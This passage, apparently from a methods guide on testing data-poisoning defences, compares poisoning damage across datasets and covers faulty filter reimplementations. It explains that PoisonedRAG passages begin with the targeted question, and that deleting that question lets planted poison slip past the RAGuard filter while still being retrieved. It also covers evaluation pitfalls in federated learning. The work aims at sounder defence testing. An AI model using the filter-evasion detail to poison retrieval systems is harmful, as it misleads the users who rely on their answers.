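| MNIST 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low initial error does not indicate that a dataset resists poisoning. The filtered Enron dataset has the lowest error without poison and the largest increase with it, while Adult has the highest initial error but only a small increase.

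Separation matters because the same shift in the decision boundary adds more error when the classes are closer together. For example, if two classes form bell curves of equal width with centres six standard deviations apart, a boundary halfway between them gives an error of 0.13%, and moving it by one standard deviation raises the error to 1.1%. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the same move raises the error from 15.9% to 26.1%. The permitted range matters because distant points move the boundary more. For one-dimensional data of this kind, Suya and colleagues prove that the best attack places all of its poison at the two ends of the range.

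For general data, they prove that the error under any attack is at most the clean classifier's average loss plus the poisoning budget times the largest loss possible within the permitted range. This limit is often loose, and neither ratio in the table predicts the actual increase in error. The ratios also don't always rank the data sets correctly. Judged by distance relative to spread, dogs and fish should be harder to poison than 4s and 9s, but the attacks did more damage on dogs and fish.

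Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, but one of their experiments comes closer to testing the cause. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from several neural networks, some better trained than others. With better features, the classes were further apart relative to both measures, and the same poisoning budget added less error. The correlation between the added error and each ratio was −0.98, although better features may also differ in other ways.

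Suppose a defence keeps the added error below 5 points on MNIST's 1s and 7s with 3% poison. An undefended classifier does the same, so the result is no evidence for the defence. The experimenter should repeat the test on a dataset like Enron, where poisoning does more damage to an undefended classifier.

#### Is the defence rejecting everything?

A faulty copy of a defence can also appear to withstand an attack. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters that screen documents before a language model reads them. One filter, DRS, flags documents that differ from clean ones along directions in which clean documents hardly vary. In an earlier draft, their version of DRS caught almost all the poison in a medical collection, but it also rejected 94.5% of the clean documents instead of the intended 1%.

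Kumar and Sahaym had fitted the filter to 199 clean documents, each represented by 384 numbers. With so few documents, the sample doesn't vary at all in at least 185 directions. Any new document, clean or poisoned, is likely to differ along some of them and look suspicious. After they used the amount of data that the DRS paper specifies and set the threshold on separate documents, the false-positive rate fell from 0.945 to 0.035, but the corrected filter missed 70% of the poison.

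The false-positive rate was 94.5% against a target of 1%, so anyone could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the cause. Another useful check is to run the original code alongside the copy. Kumar and Sahaym did this for two other filters, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, and report that their copy of TrustRAG agreed with the original.

### When theory and experiment agree

An apparent match needs as much checking as a mismatch, because an experimenter who gets the expected answer has less reason to look for errors. Checking a match means finding out whether experimental choices alone could have produced it.

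If an experimenter chooses the constant in the formula because it fits the results, as Lu and colleagues did with the two-class constant, the fit isn't evidence for the theory.

The way the experimenter tunes the attack can also produce an apparent match. If they spend a week improving it at the predicted threshold and an hour at half that budget, the system may appear to break at the threshold. Tuning the attack equally hard at lower budgets will show whether it could have succeeded there. In distributed training, the server's settings can have a similar effect, since a rule configured for three attackers may fail when there are four, whatever the theory predicts.

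A match is easy to obtain when the tested fractions are far apart. Suppose a theory predicts breakdown when 25% of the workers are Byzantine, and the experimenter tests 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If training first fails at 30%, the result fits the prediction, but it would fit a prediction of 21% or 29% equally well. Testing 24% and 26%, which is possible with 50 workers, would be a much stricter check.

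The choice of data sets and attacks may matter most. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, reviewed how 50 papers tested defences against poisoning in federated learning. Their follow-up, *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), argues that the field has no guidelines for such tests and that flaws in experimental set-ups create a false sense of security. About 30% of the surveyed papers used only MNIST, which resists poisoning, and 40% used simplistic attacks. If a defence passes such a test, the cause could be the data, the attack or the defence itself.

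Bugs in attack code can instead make an attack look more successful than it is. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks in federated learning, identifies bugs in the official code of several attacks that inflated their reported success. An attack that seems to break a defence exactly where a theory predicts might do so only because of such a bug.

Kumar and Sahaym found a subtler problem in tests of document filters. PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, starts each planted passage with the exact question it targets, which makes the passage easy to recognise. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the language model's search system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but a filter called RAGuard missed 76% of the poison, up from 19%.

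They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences. At least eight used poison that contained the question, and five others used poison with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many clean documents the defence rejected at the threshold it would use in practice. Kumar and Sahaym's own tests used only 40 questions per collection, and their RAGuard was a copy, so it could contain the same kind of error as their first version of DRS. But anyone can rerun the deletion test on the original passages.

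### What others need in order to check a comparison

A published comparison should include:

- the theorem, its threat model and its failure criterion, with the value of every constant and when the experimenter fixed it
- the poisoning budget as a count, the size of the clean data or the number of workers, and how many units each kind of change uses
- every attack the experimenter tried, including those that failed, with its knowledge of the defence, its tuning effort at each budget and its success without the defence
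- every budget tested, with the number of training runs and the results of unpoisoned controls
- every data set tried, including any left out of the main results, and the reason for choosing it
- the defence's performance on clean data at the same settings, including the false-positive rate if it filters anything
- the code, random seeds and numerical precision, and whether the defence is the original or a copy
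- the poisoned data exactly as they entered the system, since PoisonedRAG's public archive, for example, leaves out the question that its code adds to each passage
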